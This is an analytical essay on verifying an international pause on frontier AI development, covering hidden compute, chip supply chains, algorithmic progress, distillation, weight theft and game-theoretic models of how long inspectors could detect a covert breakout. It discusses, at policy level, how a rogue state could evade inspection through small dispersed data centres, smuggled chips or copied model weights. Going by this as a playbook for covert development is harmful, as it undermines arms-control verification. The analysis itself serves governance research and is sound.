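For now, consumer hardware is a poor way to achieve a secret breakout. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. No government could use that many devices unnoticed. Plan A treats growth in consumer hardware as a later risk. If output were on course to roughly double, which Astral Codex Ten expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments could limit production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI.

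Spreading a run across several proper data centres is much easier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Those sites are very large, but a cheat could use smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run. Twenty of them would have the 100,000 chips in the worked case. If slow connections halved the chips' utilisation, the run would take ten months instead of five, and a cheat might well accept that delay if small sites were harder to find. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

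### The few companies that make chips

Falling prices help only an actor that can get chips, and TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and which TSMC packages together with the processor. A non-state group could not reproduce any of this in secret, and few states could do so even openly.

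The Chinese company Huawei is the main exception. It accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, and it has them made through a separate supply chain, which it developed after American export controls cut off its access to TSMC. Its large data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes as the world's largest. If TSMC stopped making AI chips and Huawei did not, all growth in the supply would come from Huawei, so an agreement to limit production needs to include China.

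Even if the factories are controlled, chips can be diverted after they leave. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Even the low figure is almost three times what the five-month case requires, though evading one country's customs rules is different from hiding chips from inspectors.

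### Letting production continue or stopping it

Plan A would let chip production continue. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten compares these rules to US regulation of addictive medicines and guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few percent. It also says the Trump administration introduced several similar rules in January 2026, including checks on who buys and uses the chips, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China.

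Under this kind of agreement, newer chips could still leak to a covert project, so its breakout time could fall roughly as the five-year table shows. Production is now so large that a small leak would be enough. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, and 0.5% of that would match 10,000 H100s.

If chip production stopped everywhere, a rogue developer would have only the chips that already existed. However long the agreement had lasted, 10,000 hidden H100s would still need four years for a training run of Grok 4's size, unless methods improved. Some chips would wear out, but the decline might be slow. Developers usually stop using a chip for frontier models about four years after its release because they can buy something better. A rogue developer without that option would keep the old ones running.

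Halting production of new AI chips would be costly, because AI companies already cannot get all the chips they want. But governments could in principle do it by restricting high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, while advanced factories went on making processors for phones. Epoch estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production.

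A halt to chip production would also slow an open breakout. Manufacturers make the processor part of an AI chip about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, so a state that restarted its factories would wait about four months for the first new chips, and longer if the workers had left. If production continues, a state that withdraws can use whatever chips it has accumulated. A country with 1% of the world's AI chips in January 2026 would have needed about three months to repeat Grok 4's training run. If the world's supply of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold a year for two years after that, a country with a 1% share would need two weeks.

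## How better algorithms and spreading knowledge shorten the time

The estimate that a project with 10,000 hidden H100s would need four years to repeat Grok 4's training run assumes that it uses xAI's 2025 methods. A project that started in 2028 would probably have better methods. It might find them in published papers or learn them from people who had worked at a leading company. It might also start from another developer's model and skip most of the training.

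### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

If one developer needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2024 and another needed 10^24 FLOP to reach it in 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold in a year. Despite the name, the gain usually includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the compute, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the target score researchers choose. If the score is easy, early developers could have reached it with a little more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. If it is hard, the early methods might have needed an impractical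 amount of compute, so better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

The usual figure for language models is 3x a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). This estimate is for 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It excludes post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval is 1.5x to 64x.

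Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6x a year from newer models. They combined 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the gain from more compute, b is the quality of the methods and log is the natural logarithm. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

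This result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives about 4x a year, Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Each family has only four models, so the headline figure depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

The highest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), uses a simpler method. MIRI's researcher picked a score on an index that averages ten benchmarks, found each model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast the compute fell. Repeating this for a dozen scores gave a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of nearly 60x. Results for individual scores ranged from about 2x to 30,000x, so a few unusual models could have a large effect. The researcher expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would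 be between 2x and 200x.

In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that the result came mostly from models like Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. Anyone who matched such a model would therefore look very efficient. The critic withdrew this objection after the researcher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, and found that the median stayed at 16x while the average fell to 44x. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, but both the critic and the researcher predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall more than tenfold within a year.

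*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, gives an estimate at the low end: methods and data together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year. The experiment trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of different years from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better model design for a 3.7-fold gain. But the largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, fifty million times less than Grok 4, and some improvements may help only larger models.

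| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models with public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, some post-training | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

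Company insiders have more data but publish little of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as guessing about 4x a year.

Anson Ho, who led the studies behind the 3x and 6x figures, now guesses about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives a reason to doubt such a high number. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At 10x a year, its methods would be about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, but he is not sure the full million-fold gain can be explained.

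### Why catching up is faster than going further

MIRI's estimate is higher than the others partly because it measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has first reached it. This can differ greatly from frontier progress, which is how much further the leading developers can get with the same amount of compute by using better methods.

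A follower knows that the capability is possible and may also be able to train a model on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT and took about 3% of the compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute Google had already used to train BERT, which a rogue actor would not need either if someone else had trained the original model.

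Distillation is much less useful for going beyond the original. If the best model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation might produce a version that takes less compute, but it would not by itself produce a better model for another 10^25 FLOP. Ho and colleagues excluded models that they knew were distilled, because such a model's capabilities may depend on more compute than its final training run used. MIRI included them, since a real follower would use any model it could get. A rogue actor below the frozen frontier should expect a rate closer to MIRI's until it catches up, and closer to the frontier rate after that.

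The frontier rate is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened if someone had used the old methods with far more compute, but it could be fast. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* argues that efficiency often improves faster before anyone reaches a capability than afterwards, because the old methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach it at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that better algorithms can make new kinds of capability possible and reduce the resources needed for existing ones. The progress of a covert project that found such a method would not follow any known trend.

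### The four-year example with better methods

If the compute needed for Grok 4's capabilities falls by a factor of g each year, a project that starts after t years needs

four years ÷ g^t

on the same 10,000 H100s. At 3x a year, a project that starts after three years needs 1/27 of the original time, or about 54 days. The table gives the same calculation for other rates. It assumes that the project keeps the methods it started with.

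| Yearly fall in compute needed | Start after 1 year | Start after 2 years | Start after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 2.5 years | 19 months | 12 months |
| 3x | 16 months | 5 months | 54 days |
| 6x | 8 months | 40 days | 7 days |
| 20x | 73 days | 4 days | 4 hours |

The four hours in the last row is not a literal forecast, because MIRI's researcher forecast 20x for one year only. If that rate held for three years, a training run less than one fiftieth the size of DeepSeek-R1's could match Grok 4's capabilities. The other, lower rates still cut four years to between a week and a year. If the project also spent the same money on newer chips, with performance per dollar improving 49% a year, the 54 days would fall to about 16.

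These figures cover only the final training run, after which the project would only have matched a model from 2025.

Better methods also weaken the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Grok 4 took 500 times the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match Grok 4 with a run below the ceiling after 5.7 years. That would take 3.5 years at a factor of 6 and almost 14 years at a factor of 1.57. An agreement meant to last for decades would therefore have to lower its ceiling from time to time or slow down research.

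Scher and colleagues explain that the draft also lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a year-long training run on the cluster could match Grok 4 after about seven years, and at 6x a year after a little over four. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects counting chips to stop working at some point if progress continues, for example if one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Published methods can't be taken back the way smuggled chips can be seized, and Barnett, who works at MIRI, classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

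### Whether methods would keep improving during a halt

These extrapolations assume that methods would improve as fast during a halt as they did while companies were competing to build bigger models. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that if only compute were limited, progress would continue at about half its recent pace. On their scale, the best models have improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods would still add about 0.3 units a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 units a year, developers would need almost two years to make an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

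Their calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs and large ones, but they had too little data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with the size of the run.

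Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold gain at any scale. The 2024 study behind the 3x figure estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold for small runs, and 3,360-fold when they extrapolated to the much larger runs of 2023. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data accounted for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

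On this account, companies found a few important methods and gained more from them each year by using more compute, without having to keep finding new ones that mattered as much. If training runs stopped growing, this source of progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the idea with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the amount of training compute, and suppose that

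capability = min(A, T) × T.

If algorithms (A) and compute (T) are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because T is still 10. If T then rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000, compared with 1,000 if A had stayed at 10. Under a halt, researchers could therefore make discoveries that had no effect until somebody used more compute.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues used models with fewer than 30 million weights and extrapolated the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. The 2024 study found that this kind of scale-dependent gain was negligible, although it used data from existing models rather than experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large runs because their compute kept growing. If it stopped growing, they might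 look for methods that worked well with the compute they had.

Scale-dependence would also do little to stop a large covert project. A single H100 could finish the small runs in these experiments in minutes. A project with 10,000 H100s could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in a year, roughly ten thousand times the size of the 2023 runs to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. It could use any existing method that needs scale, though a halt might leave it with fewer new methods.

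How much a chip limit would reduce the number of new methods found depends on how much compute researchers need to find one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated this for 36 innovations used in Meta's and DeepSeek's models. The published experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. A limit of eight H100s per research group would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep twice that many chips without monitoring, which is one reason it also restricts research.

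Barnett counted only reported experiments, so the true totals, including failures, are higher. He also left out post-training and companies' secret methods. The compute behind innovations has been growing by about 2.5x a year, and if that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would involve around 1,000 H100s. A limit on compute would then slow research more than it would have in the past. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, a model nearly as good as the leading ones whose developers worked under hardware constraints, as evidence that even strict controls would not stop progress.

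These findings are compatible. The inventors of the Transformer needed very little compute, but most of its benefit appeared only when companies used it in large runs. During a halt, researchers could keep proposing ideas but couldn't find out which ones worked at scale. Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that many ideas look good in small runs and fail in large ones. A covert project with thousands of chips could run the tests that everyone else had given up, and it might start with a long list of untested ideas from the open literature.

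### AI systems as researchers

The estimates above describe research done mostly by people. Scher and colleagues report that by 2025 some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial share of their code, and OpenAI's researchers have since greatly increased their use of coding agents. The search for better training data may be especially suited to automation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error, changing the data and training another model to see whether it performs better.

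Whether AI systems that do research would make progress explosive depends on the returns to research. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, these systems could improve themselves faster and faster. If r is below 1, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Ho reports estimates of r both above and below 1. He thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent an explosion, since new methods still need large training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly finds that data would cause delay, but predicts that progress will keep accelerating.

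AI systems built before a halt would still exist, and under Plan A they would be about as capable as the most gifted humans. A covert project with a copy of such a system could use it to improve algorithms. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without any large training run for inspectors to notice. The more capable AI is when the halt begins, the less safe it is to assume that algorithms would keep improving at the past rate of 3x a year. This is a good reason to halt before AI can do most of the research, although nobody knows exactly where that point is.

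### How knowledge and models spread

Diffusion is the spread of methods, models and know-how from leaders to followers. It happens most easily through publication. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and the leading companies have all built on it. Even if companies kept their methods secret, some employees who knew them would change jobs or move abroad. Large private collections of training data spread less easily, because a follower has to copy or rebuild them. If better data is behind most recent progress, published papers may be less useful to a rogue actor than the 3x figure implies.

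A rogue actor can also skip the original training run by downloading an open-weight model, then improve it through post-training, which usually takes much less compute. Epoch AI's survey of the evidence includes an estimate that a single post-training technique typically improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. On some science and mathematics tests, the early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved by as much as they would have with about 10 times the training compute. These models cost more to run, but a rogue actor with one important task may accept that.

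If the leader keeps its weights private, a follower may still be able to distil the model by training another model on its answers. If distilling Grok 4 reduced the compute needed by the same proportion as distilling BERT into DistilBERT did, 10,000 H100s would need about six weeks instead of four years. That ratio comes from a small model several years old, so it is only an illustration. Distillation may have helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months, but analysts disagree about how much of China's progress it explains.

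Companies can make distillation harder by restricting who uses their models. Anthropic, for example, reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. An agreement that lets the public keep using the frozen models would make such restrictions difficult to enforce, because ordinary customers also see the answers used for distillation.

Theft is the fastest route because a stolen model needs no training. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in a little more than two hours. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but the finished model can run on a small cluster, so counting large clusters would not stop someone who only needed to run a stolen model.

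Deleting a dangerous model would not restore the situation that existed before it was trained. Even if the owner destroyed every copy, the owner could not prove this to a rival. A party that kept a copy would have a breakout time of roughly how long it takes to load the files. An agreement therefore has to take effect before anyone trains the forbidden system.

### What the lag of open models does and does not measure

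Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Readers can easily mistake these lags for breakout times.

Lag estimates compare two groups of developers that are both still improving their models. If the leaders stopped in January and the open developers continued as before, a four-month lag implies that the open developers would reach the leaders' level around May. Those four months are an estimate of catch-up time, the time a follower needs to match a leader that has stopped. The estimate assumes that the followers keep buying chips and can still learn from the leaders' models. After May, a covert project anywhere could download a model at the level where the leaders stopped, instead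 of training one.

A follower's lag behind the leader does not show how long anyone would need to go beyond the frontier. A follower that has stayed four months behind for years has improved as fast as the leader, but the same lag could have two causes. The follower might depend on the leader's outputs and published ideas, in which case it would slow down or stall soon after catching up with a frozen frontier. Or it might do good research of its own but have been held back by a shortage of chips, in which case it could pass the frontier four months after the freeze and keep going.

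The lag also does not apply to every rogue actor. A party that was at the frontier when it signed has nothing to catch up on. A covert project with 10,000 old chips has far less compute than the companies that publish open models, so it could not keep up with them by training its own models. The published figures also measure the lag from models that the leaders have released. If a company had a better model in its laboratory when the halt began, outsiders would be further behind than those figures indicate, but the company's government would have a head start that its rivals might not know about.

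## Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

A long pause makes it easier for a follower to overtake the paused leader, even if neither country improves its models in the meantime. Gan's paper explains why and estimates how long an agreement could last as a result. In its main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and the planned pause is 36 months.

### How a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped

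The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research moves it forward by an amount a each month. It also learns from the leader through diffusion, which Gan assumes closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is

a + δG.

Once the leader halts, the gap closes and the follower has less and less left to copy. It slows down until only its own research remains. If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted,

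catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, had been keeping pace with the leader, and got about 80% of its progress from diffusion. If the gap is measured in months of progress at the old pace, a is about 0.20, δ is about 0.133 and u is about 3.9. The catch-up time is then ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months.

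| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Follower's speed compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. If it had relied entirely on its own research, at a constant speed, it would have caught up in six months.

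The formula also covers a leader that slows down instead of stopping. In this example, the follower would never quite overtake a leader that kept going at a fifth of its old speed, because the leader would match the pace of the follower's own research. But the follower would end up right behind, so the leader would have almost no time to respond if it later stopped.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan assumes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, then calculates how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for both to be true.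 That share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the true share. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that company is also six months behind, none of its progress could come from diffusion.

### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

If both countries comply with a pause, neither country's models improve, so the gap between them does not change. But both countries keep installing chips to serve customers and do other permitted work. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months, and that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. Research speed would therefore double every year.

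A follower that starts cheating after one year does its own research twice as fast as it could have on the first day, and one that starts after two years does it four times as fast. Changing only a in the formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2 after one year and 5.1 after two. Gan's full model, in which the follower's research also accelerates while it is cheating, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

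Because the visible gap stays the same, an agreement might keep a rule that was reasonable only at the start. Suppose inspectors must find any violation within a year, and the follower starts cheating at month 12. If inspectors find the project ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before they found it. The deadline has to get shorter as the pause goes on, or the pause has to end sooner.

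AI Futures Project warns of a similar danger, comparing the compute that an agreement leaves unused for AI development to dry tinder. If the agreement collapsed, developers could turn all of it to research at once, and progress might be very fast. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds, in a model of competition between companies, that giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, although it does not always make a catastrophe more likely.

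The faster the follower's compute grows, the faster the window shrinks. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, whereas Epoch AI recently estimated that the world's stock of compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. If chip production stopped, the catch-up time would not change in this model. But the model leaves out improvements in methods during the pause. If researchers kept publishing better algorithms, a follower that cheated later would benefit from them as well as from its extra chips, and the window would shrink faster.

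### How monitoring costs limit what countries will accept

As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, the 32% chance of detection that deters cheating requires an average of m findings per month in a window of w months, where

m = 0.383 ÷ w.

Since monitoring costs each country 27 times m and the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, both will pay for it only if

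27 × 0.383 ÷ w ≤ 1.5,

which gives the minimum window of 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this level at month 18.9 of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Average time in which inspectors must find a project | Cost to each country | Value of the agreement after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
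| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating with enough funding, but each country would have to pay 1.80 to protect a gain of 1.5. At that price both would rather race, so the agreement fails before monitoring becomes technically impossible.

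The cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment. It excludes Coe and Vaynman's main concern, that inspectors might learn things useful in a war. A government that worried about this would have another reason to refuse intrusive inspections, so it would leave the agreement earlier.

These costs cover only enough monitoring to deter cheating, and a cheat would still have a 68% chance of success. If governments insisted on a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time, monitoring would cost each of them about 5.2 with a 12-month window, more than three times what the agreement is worth. They could afford it on the first day only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

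### What moves the date

Most of the changes that Gan tries move the end date by months, and some prevent an agreement from starting.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would accept the monitoring |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to respond | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
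| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race | 2.9 |

Halving the cost of monitoring would sustain the agreement for almost the whole pause. After month 31.8, less time remains until the scheduled restart than the follower would need to catch up. Plan A has a longer, five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's equations imply that even at half the monitoring cost, the window would become too short around month 37, almost two years before such a pause ends.

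An agreement becomes impossible to start once monitoring costs about 74% more than in the main example. Nobody knows whether monitoring a real agreement would cost more or less than that.

The main example also assumes that the leader can respond immediately. Each month of delay in responding shortens the window by a month, and the first month of delay brings the end date forward by about four months. If the leader needed more than about five months to respond, the agreement could not begin. A country restarting research it had shut down could plausibly need that long.

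Safety research helps in a different way, by making the pause safer and so worth more to both countries. They will then pay more for monitoring and have less to gain from cheating. In the main example, the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate. If the agreement required it to match the leader and inspectors checked that it did, the probability of catastrophe with a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6% in Gan's simulation. The shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 to 5.4 months, and the agreement would last until month 25.5.

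The size of this benefit is doubtful. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe during a joint pause was 2.3%, and cutting it by about a third removed only 0.7 percentage points. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% chance used in the game, which removes 3.2 points. By the paper's rule that each point adds about two months, a reduction of 0.7 points would extend the agreement by only a month and a half. The general idea still seems sound, especially if inspectors could check safety research during visits they were already making.

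### Countries that are closer together

In the main example, the follower's own research proceeds at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability, equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower that is stronger at research relies less on diffusion, so it slows down less as it approaches a frozen leader. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and varies how much of its progress comes from its own research.

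| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| none | 71% | 6.0 months | never |
| none, and equal compute | 100% | 4.4 months | never |

According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the United States has about five times as much compute as China. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so if both countries used their compute equally well, China's research speed would be about 45% of the American speed. The case in the table closest to this ends after 2.5 months.

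This is probably too pessimistic for a secret breakout. China's compute is spread over many companies, and AI Futures Project puts DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1%. A covert project could use only the chips China had hidden. To give the project 1.7% of the American total, China would need to hide about a twelfth of its own compute, and catching up would then take at least as long as in the main example. If China instead withdrew openly and used all its compute, it would catch up much faster, but the United States would know on the first day, so only the response delay would have to fit within the shorter catch-up time.

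If the two countries are equally capable, the window is the time a secret project needs to build a decisive lead. If a 12-month lead is decisive, Gan's formula for the window after d months of pause is

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)).

The time to respond is 12 months on the first day of the pause, 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. The agreement lasts until month 12.4. If a lead of nine months is decisive, the agreement lasts until month 5.7, and if a decisive lead is 18 months, it lasts until month 22.8.

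The leader might also cheat. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, although the leader's compute is growing too. If the leader's breakout speeds up as it would between equals, the follower runs out of time first, and the agreement again ends at month 12.4. So an agreement might fail because the follower no longer felt safe, even if the leader was satisfied with the inspections.

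### How much the dates can be trusted

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint published in November 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and reports having checked the output. The main figures follow from the published equations, but this doesn't show that the equations describe a real rivalry.

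The conclusion that the window shrinks is much more certain than any of the dates. It requires only that the follower's compute keeps growing and that more compute lets the follower work faster. It also depends little on how quickly AI would advance without a pause. Gan assumes that a developer going at full speed would need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Doubling this to 36 months moves the end date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

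The dates depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs. The monitoring cost is just as uncertain, since no one has yet built the system it would fund. "Month 18.9" is therefore best read as an example of how these inputs combine to produce a date, and its decimal place means very little.

#### What the follower gains by passing the leader

In the game, a breakout counts as successful once the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. But after that the follower can't learn any more from the leader, and its own research is slow. By Gan's equations, a follower that cheated from the first day would not finish until about month 48, while a leader that waited for the scheduled restart would finish at month 39.6.

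If only the final milestone mattered, the leader would have much longer to respond than the main example suggests, but this window would also shrink during the pause. A follower that started cheating at month 24 would need about 27 months to finish, instead of the 48 needed from the first day. In a five-year pause, a follower that cheated from the first day would finish a year before the leader was due to restart. That result depends on the strong assumption that compute grows fourfold every year for four years.

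*AI Breakout Time* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, measures breakout time from the most capable permitted model to a dangerous one. It proposes setting the permitted level so that a skilled and well-funded rogue actor would need two to three years to build a dangerous model from there. The true time might be much shorter than the estimate, but a three-year target leaves some chance that governments would have at least one year. If someone published a better algorithm during the pause, the authority in charge would lower the permitted level and might order developers to delete their best models.

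That would restore some of the distance to dangerous AI, but it might not restore the window in Gan's game. If the leader deleted its best model and the follower had nothing comparable to delete, the gap between them would narrow and the follower could overtake sooner. The leader would face less danger from superintelligence but more from its rival, so a government that cared mainly about its lead would probably refuse.

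#### The scenario's own risk of catastrophe

In the game, the chance of catastrophe is 10% for a joint pause and 40% for a race, but in Gan's simulation of the same scenario it is 2.3% for a 36-month joint pause and 80% for a race. With the simulated figures, the leader's threat to restart is not credible until month 6.1, and by month 10.4 the necessary monitoring has become too expensive, so the agreement can hold only between those months. It is hard to see how the two countries would reach month 6.1, since nothing in the game stops the follower from cheating before then.

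Lower risks don't solve the problem. The 80% figure rests on an assumption, also from AI Futures Project, that a full-speed takeoff by the leader would carry a 75% risk. If that risk is 25% instead, a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But avoiding a race is then worth less, so neither country will pay much for monitoring. The agreement lasts a few days at the baseline cost and 5.3 months at half the cost. The 18.9 months therefore depends on risks that the simulation takes as inputs.

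The simulated benefits of a pause also depend on what happens after one country finishes. Gan assumes that the first country to reach the final milestone also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop it. Under this assumption, a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe to 7%. If both countries continue until they finish, the risk after the same pause is 79%, mostly because the trailing country does less safety research.

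### A model in which danger makes restraint easier

A second recent model leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about high risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at a steady speed below that maximum. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by pacing, which means developing AI only as fast as safety research advances. In one version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay.

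How long a delay the firms can tolerate depends on the danger:

- If the danger is low, they race however quickly each can see what the other is doing.
- At intermediate levels, they can keep pacing if the delay is short enough, because each expects the other to race once it discovers cheating.
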